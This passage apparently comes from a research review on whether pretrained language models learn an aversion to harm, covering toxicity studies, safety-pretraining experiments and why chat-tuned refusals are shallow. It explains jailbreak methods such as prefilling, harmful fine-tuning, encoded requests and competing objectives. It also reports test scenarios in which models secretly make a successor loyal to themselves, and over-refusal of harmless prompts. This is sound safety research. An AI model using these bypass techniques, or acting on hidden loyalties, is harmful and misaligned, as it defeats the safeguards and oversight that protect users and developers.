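Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that cannot be right, because they report an expected maximum score of 0.84 for the Llama base model on toxic prompts, and an average can't be higher than a maximum. The percentages are more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, as in the 2020 study. If so, both base models produced toxic text at least once for nearly every toxic prompt, and chat tuning reduced this share far less for toxic prompts than for non-toxic ones.

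Much of the output continued in the tone of the prompt, with insults following insults and sexual text following sexual prompts. But one printed fragment of output after an insulting prompt is a refusal, in which the speaker says they can't engage with that kind of language. The example does not identify the model, but the wording is that of a chatbot.

Base models' toxic continuations are evidence against a strong general aversion to harm, since a model that avoided harm in every context would presumably also avoid joining in with abuse. But toxicity is a poor measure of harm. A toxicity scorer would give a low score to a calm, accurate guide to breaking into a house and a high score to a victim swearing at the burglar. The scoring tool also makes errors. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-2's outputs by hand and agreed with the tool's labels about 80% of the time, and they cite evidence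 that such tools overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities.

### Stories before and after chat tuning

Fiction is a better place to look for disapproval, because it describes harmful acts without helping anyone commit them. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how the base version of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and versions from three successive stages of its chat tuning continue the same stories. They took 3,353 human-written stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, and cut each one at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length. The models then wrote five continuations from each point.

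A classifier labelled the emotion of every sentence. In the human endings of the *New Yorker* stories, about 41% of sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. These emotions became less common with chat tuning, and neutral sentences became more common. The jumps in topic from one sentence to the next were also more uniform in size than in the human endings. Their variation was 8.0% below the human level for the base model and 15.1% below it after the first stage of tuning, and it fell further after that.

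The tuned models also adapted less to the story they were continuing. Human stories from *The New Yorker* differ greatly in style from those on a free self-publishing site, but by the last stage of tuning, more than 90% of that difference had disappeared from the models' continuations. This suggests that with harmful stories, a base model would follow the genre fairly closely, while a chat-tuned model would give a crime novel and a workshop exercise much the same ending.

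However, less conflict does not mean more disapproval, since a story about a quiet poisoning may contain no angry sentences and a moral argument about one may contain many. Li and colleagues also gave the base model raw text but gave the tuned models a chat template with an instruction to continue, so the difference between the base model and the first tuned model reflects both training and format. Comparisons between successive tuned models isolate the effect of tuning better because those models all used the same format.

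Other studies have looked at happy endings, villains and morals, but only in stories from finished products, not base models. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted stories by how their characters' fortunes changed. Fortunes fell gradually in 14.6% of human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and rose gradually in 4.4% of human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests training on human feedback as one possible reason. In *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), characters were more often symbolic in model-written stories than in human ones, and the models tended to tie up loose ends. The paper conjectures that the model-written stories contain more lessons for the reader, but did not count the lessons.

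*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) comes closer to testing harmful stories by asking models to play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. The portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, which they often replaced with crude aggression, and models with strong safety tuning did especially badly. These results are consistent with chat tuning making villains harder to write, but this remains a hypothesis because the study did not include base versions for comparison. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect support, since Olmo-3-7B generally got better at writing characters such as the ill-intentioned Alex before any chat tuning.

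### Wrongdoing and its consequences

Wrongdoers in human stories are often punished, and a base model could learn this pattern without learning to avoid wrongdoing. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 short narratives written by paid online workers. Each one states a social norm, a situation and a goal, then describes one way of reaching the goal that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a likely consequence of each.

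Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell moral actions from immoral ones. Given only the action, it was right about 79% to 84% of the time. Given the action and its consequence, but not the norm or the situation, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, because the workers who wrote the consequences tended to give good actions good results and bad actions bad results. They were told to write plausible consequences, but were not required to make wrongdoing end badly.

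If burglars often get caught in the stories a base model was trained on, they will often get caught in the stories it writes. But even a model that always sends the burglar to prison has to write the burglary first, and the ending makes no difference to someone who wants to know how he got in. A story that condemns the crime can therefore include the same details that an assistant would have withheld by refusing.

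Emelin and colleagues also had language models write the actions, and people checked whether these followed or broke the norm as intended. Given the norm, situation and goal, BART succeeded for 69% of moral actions and 62% of immoral ones. When also given the consequence, it succeeded for 78% and 59%. The raters judged only 200 examples, so the 7-point gap could be chance, but the 19-point gap is probably real.

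BART may have missed more of the immoral targets only because breaking a norm on purpose is harder to write. For example, a dog owner can follow the norm of keeping pets on a leash in many ordinary ways, but can break it only by letting the dog loose. The imbalance probably didn't come from the researchers' further training of BART on their own stories, which contain equal numbers of moral and immoral actions, so it could also reflect a preference for good behaviour left over from pretraining.

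The experiment also doesn't specify who is speaking. On the simulator view, a base model should complete "Reading her diary was" with a harsher judgement when the sentence follows a school counsellor's name than when it follows the name of the boy who read the diary. Harsh judgements for both speakers would be better evidence of a general aversion, especially if the text had already established that the boy saw nothing wrong with what he did.

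### The comparison that is missing

Nobody seems to have given the same violent or criminal stories to a base model and its chat-tuned version and recorded whether the crime goes ahead and who objects to it. Li and colleagues' method could be adapted for this quite easily. Researchers would choose published crime stories and news reports, cut them shortly before the harmful act, and pair each one with a harmless version, such as one in which a man climbs through his own window because he has lost his keys. Both models would continue each text twice, once as raw text and once in a chat template, to separate the effect of tuning from that of the format.

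For each continuation, human readers would record whether the act happens and how much usable detail the text includes. They would separately note whether a character objects, whether the narrator objects, whether the wrongdoer suffers for the act, whether the text ends with a moral and whether it breaks off with a refusal. Searching for refusal phrases would be useless here because a burglar in a story may also apologise. The readers would label the original endings in the same way to provide a human baseline. Continuations would also have to be long enough to reach the consequences, since a limit of 256 tokens would cut many of them off during the burglary.

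If base models have learned a general aversion, burglars in their continuations should turn back more often than burglars in the original stories, and this gap should be larger than any similar gap in the harmless versions. If they are simulating human authors, the crime should go ahead about as often as in the originals, and characters and narrators should disapprove about as much. Running the test on both LLaMA 1 and Olmo 3 would help identify the source of any refusals. If Olmo 3 sometimes stops a story to apologize but LLaMA 1 never does, the apologies most likely come from chatbot text in Olmo 3's training data.

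## Training experiments: changing the text a base model learns from

Comparing released models such as LLaMA 1 and Olmo 3 cannot isolate the effect of their training text, but researchers who train their own models can change the text and keep the rest the same. If m(D) is the share of harmful continuations from a model trained on corpus D, and D′ is an altered version of that corpus, then

m(D′) − m(D)

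is the effect of the alteration, apart from chance variation between training runs.

This difference is causal evidence, but one alteration to the text often combines several changes. Replacing a burglar's manual with an article on what burglary does to its victims both removes the manual and adds the article. Separating the two effects requires training more than two models, and each takes a lot of computing power. Sam and colleagues needed 32 high-end processors for six or seven days to train one model with 1.7 billion parameters. The models in these experiments are therefore small, and researchers rarely train the same one twice.

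### Scoring, rewriting and tagging web text

*Safety Pretraining*, the source of the completion test with unfinished harmful instructions, changed its training text in several steps. The original text consisted of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

The researchers first scored passages for harm, from 0 for safe text up to 5. They had a GPT-4 model score a sample and give a short reason for each score, then trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples. A second model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored the text using the same instructions as GPT-4. The researchers kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful passages but also flags more harmless ones.

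A Llama 3.1 model rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with an invitation to post comments. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they are a painful part of history. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

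The researchers turned passages scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, some of which also suggest an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations, so the model also saw people such as teachers and students refusing. A chat-tuned Llama model then rewrote the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

In the last step, tagging, the researchers inserted a special token marking potentially unsafe content at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so the probability it assigns to the token serves as a running estimate of how harmful the text is. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this estimate to choose among several candidate continuations. At each step, it discards the half most likely to produce the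 token next, then keeps those of the rest to which the model assigns the highest probability.

### Where the 11% comes from

*Safety Pretraining* reports in its text that the base model's harmful completions fell from 44% with ordinary pretraining to 11% with safety pretraining. The accompanying chart has three values, and going by the order of its legend, the lowest is for safety pretraining combined with SafeBeam.

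| Stage and test | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unfinished harmful text | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After chat tuning with safety examples, harmful requests | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further tuning on school mathematics, harmful requests | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Two other results support this reading. A separate chart shows 23.0% for the model with all the added texts after mathematics tuning, matching the middle column, and the prose gives about 8% for tagged pretraining at that stage, matching the last column. The September 2025 revision of *Safety Pretraining* still attributes 11% to safety pretraining alone, but 28.8% is the better figure for the base model under ordinary decoding. The headline reduction from 38.8% to 8.4% describes models after both rounds of tuning, apparently with SafeBeam.

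The altered text lowered the base model's rate of harmful completions by 15.3 percentage points, and SafeBeam lowered it by another 17.2. Only the first reduction reflects a change in what the model tends to write. With SafeBeam, the model estimates how harmful each candidate is, but an algorithm outside the model uses those estimates to avoid harmful text. The second reduction is therefore evidence that the model recognizes harm, not that it is averse to it. Some of that reduction may also come from replacing random sampling with a search for probable text. The chart has no result for such a search without the tag, so it doesn't show how much.

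The 15.3-point change is more interesting because it appears in unfinished text, where there is no assistant and no request. The added text evidently affected more than the replies of a character called Assistant. However, a model that perfectly imitated its training text would also have changed, because fewer passages in the altered corpus go on to the harmful act. A model with an aversion would continue to the harmful act less often than passages in the new corpus do, but nobody measured how often those passages do.

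### One kind of text at a time

*Safety Pretraining* also added its texts one kind at a time, but measured the effect only after both rounds of tuning, first on chat and then on mathematics problems. Immediately after chat tuning, all the models had harmful-response rates near zero, so any differences between them would have been hard to see. The mathematics tuning, though unrelated to safety, removed many of the refusals and made the differences visible again. The rates below are therefore not comparable with the base-model scores.

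| Pretraining text | Harmful-response rate after both rounds of tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | |
| Only passages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| With moral education added | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

The paper's text gives 20.0% for the last row, in the revision as well, and describes moral education as bringing the largest gain. Neither figure supports this, because even a fall from 25.1% to 20.0% would be smaller than the falls from the rewritten passages and the refusals. Moral education may look weaker than it is because the researchers added it last, and its articles retell the refusal dialogues, so the model had already seen much of their content.

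The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is the clearest evidence that explanations of harm make a difference. The model in the second row was already trained without any of the harmful passages, so removing them can't explain why it did 10 points worse than the next model. But each rate probably comes from a single training run, so the 5-point rise after filtering could be partly chance.

The table also shows that the effect of pretraining can outlast chat tuning, though the remaining protection is modest. *Safety Pretraining* describes the safety-pretrained models' loss of safety after mathematics tuning as marginal, but their harmful-response rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0% with ordinary decoding.

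### Why safe text alone can make a model less safe

Sam and colleagues found a similar result in base models. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, using the same architecture and texts as *Safety Pretraining*. One model's training data included the rewritten passages and refusals from the start. Two others trained on safe text alone until these were added 20% or 60% of the way through, and the fourth trained only on safe text. On the completion test with ordinary sampling, the safe-only model was the least safe, and the two models with later additions were the safest.

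A lack of ability does not explain why the other models wrote fewer harmful completions. The model that saw the additions from the start averaged 37.2% on a set of general benchmarks, and the safe-only model averaged 36.1%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. If low ability made completions harmless, the safe-only model should have written more harmless completions than the model that saw the additions from the start.

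*Safety Pretraining* suggests that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The simulator view offers a more specific explanation, which is plausible but untested. In a corpus of safe text, a sentence that begins "To open the lock, start by" nearly always continues with instructions, because locksmiths and people who have lost their keys have no reason to stop. A model trained on this corpus can continue the same way when the lock is on a sister's diary. It also hasn't seen columnists condemn snooping, because a filter that removes passages about harm removes objections along with instructions.

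*Beyond Safe Data* describes an artificial medical setting, built so that models can easily generalise from safe training data to unsafe behaviour. A model can therefore produce harmful output even when every document it learned from is acceptable on its own. In this setting, adding reflections on safety during pretraining prevented unsafe behaviour better than filtering or rewriting the data did.

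Filtering can still prevent harmful answers by removing knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025) as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of chosen technical subjects. This works best for information that is hard to reconstruct from other text, unlike how to open a diary or write an insult. A model that can't explain a dangerous procedure because it never read about it is safer in that respect, but its failure doesn't come from an aversion to harm.

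### Adding abuse instead of removing it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, changed the corpus in the opposite direction. They trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models for each proportion, from different random starting points, which few of these studies did.

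They used Perspective API to score the models' output on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, the second of which covers 13 demographic groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output. The table compares models trained without 4chan posts with models trained on text that was 10% 4chan posts.

| Method applied after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
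|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| A prompt calling for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Preference tuning | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Without any of the methods in the table, the base model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text alone, as expected of a simulator trained on more abuse. But every method reduced its toxicity to below that of the clean-text model. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity.

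Prompting is the most informative of these methods because it changes only the context. On RealToxicityPrompts, asking for respectful text had almost no effect on the clean model's score but lowered the other model's by 21 points. The other model had apparently learned the difference between abusive and respectful text better, so it responded more to the request.

Li and colleagues explain this by how neatly a model represents toxicity internally. Each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's activations, and they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

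Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

A concept with low entanglement is easier to suppress without disturbing other concepts. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as a rare concept became more common in the training data. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement directly in Olmo-1B, but simple classifiers that detected toxic text from the model's activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average when the model was trained with 25% 4chan posts.

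Steering to suppress toxicity made both models worse at general text prediction, and strong steering did more harm to the model trained on 4chan posts. The benefit also depended on steering. Without it, an attack that optimises a string of text to elicit harmful answers succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 out of 200 prompts, which could be due to chance.

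The same posts made the model both better at recognising toxic language and more likely to write it, so this experiment shows especially clearly that a model can recognise toxic language without being averse to it.

### Early and late additions

The models of Sam and colleagues show a similar gap between recognizing harmful text and avoiding writing it. Classifiers most easily distinguished safe from harmful text using the activations of the model that saw the additions from the start, particularly when the additions included tags. That model also did best with SafeBeam, which depends on recognition. But with ordinary sampling, the models that began with safe text alone wrote fewer harmful completions. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that early additions might interfere with learning basic language and produce shallow rules.

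The four models were also trained on different amounts of added text. The model that started at 0% had the most but was not the safest, so timing probably matters too. The differences were again clearest after tuning on mathematics, when the model that started at 20% did best under ordinary sampling.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, isolated the effect of the text used at the end of pretraining. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens, and trained each on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text that pairs a harmful scenario with an unsafe draft reply and a critique or revision of that reply. All six then went through the same chat tuning, which included refusals, and the same preference tuning for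 general quality.

After chat tuning, the safety copy refused no more harmful requests than the web copy. Preference tuning then removed many of the refusals in both. Lu and colleagues call this loss erosion:

E = refusal rate after chat tuning − refusal rate after preference tuning

Averaged over three request sets, E was 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy. The gap between the two copies was largest on XSTest's unsafe requests, where the web copy lost 51.9 points and the safety copy lost 35.7. The results varied little across three tuning runs, and the effect also appeared in Pythia-1B.

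Lu and colleagues found that training on 500 million tokens of safety text made the refusals a model learned later more durable. It did not make the model more reluctant to answer before chat tuning or more likely to refuse after it, which suggests that the text had not made the model averse to harm. A third copy of the model, trained on prose about how AI systems should behave and what people value, gained little or no protection. General statements of values may have less effect than examples that pair a harmful reply with a criticism of it, though this comparison rests on one corpus of each kind.

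The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, not when web text followed it. It also nearly disappeared when Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens; 500 million tokens is about one part in 8,000 of that. Still, these results make it more plausible that the small share of Tülu 3 conversations in Olmo 3's mid-training influenced its refusals.

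### Texts about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues changed the training text about AI systems, rather than the text about harm as in the experiments above. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and tested them on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The secretly loyal choice is misaligned, meaning it serves goals the developers did not intend. The prompt described the base model as an AI assistant.

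| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents were synthetic news stories, research papers, fiction and other texts, and made up about 1% of the corpus. Each scenario in the middle column had thousands of documents describing AIs in similar situations. The last column is a better test because no documents matched its scenarios, and the documents about well-behaved AIs had just as strong an effect there.

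The researchers presented both answer orders, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half of the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are therefore close to chance and don't show that the model expected AIs to behave badly. The filtered model, trained without most of the text about AI, is more informative about human writing. It picked the aligned action 69% of the time in one set of scenarios and 78% in the other. It may have learned a mild preference for aligned actions from what people generally write about honesty and duty. The wording of the aligned answers might also have made them more probable, regardless of the actions they described.

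These results fit the simulator view well. Given the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a character would do, and training on the documents changed those predictions. The results don't show that the model became averse to harm in general, because the tests always put it in the role of an AI. It might still write other characters, such as a burglar in a story, exactly as before.

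Removing harmful passages made models less safe when the test was to continue harmful text, but removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices. These results are easier to reconcile because the second filter removed bad examples of the AI character the model had to play, but left most human writing about right and wrong in the corpus.

Chat tuning weakened the effect of the documents but did not remove it. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding such documents late again produced much of the effect. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the final 1% of base training, the tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

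### How much of this comes from human writing

Adding explicit explanations of harm to the corpus reduced harmful completions in otherwise nearly identical models, so a model of this size learns less reluctance from ordinary web text than it could. This shows what pretraining can do, but the texts that had this effect were not ordinary human writing. Language models wrote the rewritten passages, the refusals and the moral lessons, often in the patient, explanatory tone of a chatbot, so the experiment is close to deliberately contaminating the corpus with chatbot text.

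The safe-only text omits the passages in the unaltered text that scored 1 or higher, most of which people presumably wrote. Removing these passages raised the harmful-response rate by 5 points after both rounds of tuning. If that difference is real, human writing about harmful subjects made the final model slightly safer overall, even though it includes instructions and abuse as well as condemnation. It may have done so by helping the model learn from its safety examples rather than by making it averse to harm beforehand. The 4chan posts, also written by people, made the base model worse but easier to correct later.

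Researchers could measure what human condemnation contributes by collecting pages from before 2022 on the same harmful subjects, sorting them by whether the writer condemns or recommends the act, and training models on different proportions of the two. If condemnation produces a general aversion, a model trained on more of it should write fewer stories in which a burglary succeeds, even when the narrator is a burglar. If it only changes the model's predictions about who is writing, the difference between models should shrink once the context has identified the narrator.

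These results also may not hold for current commercial models, because the models tested have only 1 to 7 billion parameters and most were trained on far less text. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence as model size and the amount of data grow, but leave open whether a fixed amount of added text would be enough for a much larger model.

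## What the comparison implies for jailbreaks of chat-tuned models

People often treat a successful jailbreak as a look at the model underneath the chatbot. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts the idea carefully: safety training makes refusals more probable but leaves the ability to write harmful content intact, so a suitable trigger can bring it back. Applied to harm aversion, the argument runs as follows:

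1. A base model can produce harmful content.
2. Chat tuning mainly changes how a reply begins, and so when this content appears.
3. A jailbreak gets around that change.
4. The resulting output therefore shows what pretraining left in place, including the lack of a strong aversion to harm.

In the direct tests, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave fully harmful answers to most requests, which supports the claim about base models. The rest of the argument depends on what tuning changes and how much of that change a jailbreak undoes.

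### Where the two models differ

Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat-tuned and base models along the same harmful answers. They took the 330 HEx-PHI requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. At each position k in an answer y, both models received the request x and the tokens before that position. The researchers then measured how far apart the two predictions were:

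D_KL(aligned ‖ base) = Σ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) log [π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and "aligned" refers to the chat-tuned model. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, suppose the tuned model gives a probability of 98% to a token that opens a refusal, and the base model gives it 30%. The divergence is then about 1.09. If the tuned and base models later give 90% and 92%, respectively, to the same token, it is about 0.003.

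For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They illustrate it with an extreme case, in which h is a harmful answer and h₁ its first token:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁)

Tuning can reduce this product to zero by reducing only the first factor to zero. The model then never starts the answer, but it will finish it if someone else supplies the first token.

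A small divergence shows only that the two models agree, and it would be just as small if both tended to break off a harmful answer halfway. Evidence that they continue comes from prefilling. When Qi and colleagues supplied more and more of a harmful answer, the tuned models' harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's protection was in the first five tokens. Supplying those raised its rate to 42.1%, and supplying 40 raised it only to 57.0%.

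With 40 tokens of an answer already written, the chat-tuned model still gave fully harmful answers less often (57% of the time) than the Llama base model did with no help (68.6%). The base model would presumably give them more often with that much of an answer already written. So tuning had changed more than the opening of the model's answers, although the opening mattered most.

### Training the refusals away

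Fine-tuning attacks change the model instead of its input. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates took fewer than four passes through the examples. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

To test whether those tokens were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The harmful-response rate was 4.6% after this training, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training on the same examples. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers intervened on the opening tokens and the outcome changed.

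Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers raised Llama's rate of answering harmful requests to 87.9%, well above the base model's 68.6%. The fine-tuning evidently taught the model to answer these requests as well as removing its chat tuning, so the 87.9% rate can't measure the behavior that pretraining alone produced.

After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat-tuned Llama to summarise conversations, its harmful-response rate was 23.4%, although nothing in the data encouraged harmful answers. The same training barely affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore weaken refusals, but it doesn't always, and Llama's rate was still far from its base model's.

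### Why tuning stays near the start

Qi and colleagues trace shallow tuning to the training data. In the human-written replies a model learns from, refusals begin at the first word, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses. The model later learns from feedback on its own replies. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so this training can almost never penalise what would follow one.

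In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a reason that involves the base model. They measured how much probability the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens. Base models are therefore already good at continuing a refusal, as the experiments with supplied refusal openings also showed.

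A model learns little from tokens it already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, the training loss is −log p, and training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 when p = 0.05 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. Training therefore mostly affects the words that start the refusal, which the model predicts less well than the rest.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for probabilities close to 1, but they describe the measured values as around 0.5, where the pressure is still half its maximum. Their mechanism should therefore weaken learning at later tokens without stopping it, and the makeup of the training data probably matters too.

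Generating text from left to right can't be the whole explanation either. *A2D* (2025) measured the same divergence in diffusion language models, which can generate a reply's tokens in any order. The difference between tuned and base models again shrank during generation, regardless of the order. A diffusion model also has to fit each new token to the ones already in place, so a broader form of the argument might still apply.

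### Newer models and tuning that reaches further

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that even the latest open-weight models remained susceptible to prefilling, and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

But tuning doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals to 256 harmful requests, often placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

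| Class of attack | Harmful-response rate, original chat model | Harmful-response rate, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

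The extra training closely resembled the prefilling test, so the model's large improvement on that test is not surprising. The other attacks are a better check of whether the model learned something general. Their success rates also fell, though less consistently. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of training with random interference in the model's internal refusal mechanism, so the model had to learn to refuse even when part of the mechanism was missing. They report that the method cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

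Other recent methods have the model reason before it answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its tuned model differed strongly from the base model throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and then generates a token that marks its decision. The tuned and untuned versions differed throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and then gradually converged. This method seems to have moved the critical decision to a later point in the response, so the text after that point still depends on it.

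Divergence is also an imperfect measure of safety, because two models can diverge through formatting alone. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did. There were more of these tokens in harmful contexts, but the most frequent were punctuation and formatting.

Depth may be the wrong goal. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can switch to a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal. They argue that models should learn to recover at any point in a reply, not just to refuse for longer.

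These results make jailbreaks weaker evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. The same pretrained Llama was easy or hard to jailbreak by prefilling depending on how its developers tuned it, so a successful attack partly reflects the choice of tuning data. But the model needed special training to abandon a harmful answer, which suggests that pretraining gave it little tendency to do so.

### Competing objectives

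*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an older explanation, which is that developers train chat-tuned models to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these objectives can conflict. Some jailbreaks exploit this conflict by making a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text, or by including a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would violate.

They also describe mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model can handle an input that its safety training never covered. For example, a model may have learned in pretraining to read an unusual encoding, while its safety examples were all in ordinary language. It can then understand an encoded harmful request and answer it instead of refusing.

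Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on both principles and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all now several generations old. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. In one control experiment, they reversed an attack's instructions about how to word the reply, and the attack no longer produced any harmful answers. So that attack depended on the model obeying instructions, which models learn to do mostly through chat tuning.

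Both accounts explain prefilling in much the same way, since Wei and colleagues also say that pretraining favours continuing a reply over abruptly reversing it. They differ on encoded requests. Qi and colleagues explain what happens after a model departs from its usual refusal opening, whereas Wei and colleagues' explanation is that an encoded request may never trigger that opening. Training a model to recover from harmful openings would not necessarily help it recognise encoded requests.

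The two kinds of failure also give different evidence about harm aversion. If a model continues a harmful answer in plain English, any aversion it has was too weak to stop it. A model that answers an encoded request may not have detected the harm, just as someone who reads a language badly can pass on a message without noticing the threat in it.

### Disguised requests to base and tuned models

If the argument from jailbreaks is right, a tuned model should respond to a disguised request much as its base version does. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) make this comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They tuned three base models in three ways and gave every version 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. A judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the responses.

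| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| Tuned to imitate good replies | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Tuned on replies with safety reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| Tuned on pairs of better and worse replies | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

The prediction holds fairly well for the models tuned by imitation, which gave harmful responses 69% to 86% as often as their base versions. On StrongREJECT, a set of 420 prompts that includes both plain and disguised requests, the same tuning roughly halved the rate for Llama and cut it by more than half for Gemma and Qwen. One would expect this larger reduction on a test that includes plain requests if disguises get around much of what tuning adds.

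Tuning on pairs of replies had a much larger effect, particularly in Gemma. Disguising a request did not make the tuned Gemma behave anything like its base version. But the tuned Gemma also refused 31.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with only 0.4% for the base version. This tuning also used a different set of training examples, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

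The base models gave no harmful response to between 41% and 49% of the disguised requests. These responses may not all have been refusals, but the baseline for the tuned models' rates of harmful responses is still about 55% rather than 100%.

### Does tuning build refusal or strengthen it?

If chat tuning strengthens a refusal mechanism that the base model already has, a jailbreak that attacks this mechanism may also suppress the base model's own refusals. If tuning builds a new mechanism instead, disabling it could leave the base model's refusals intact.

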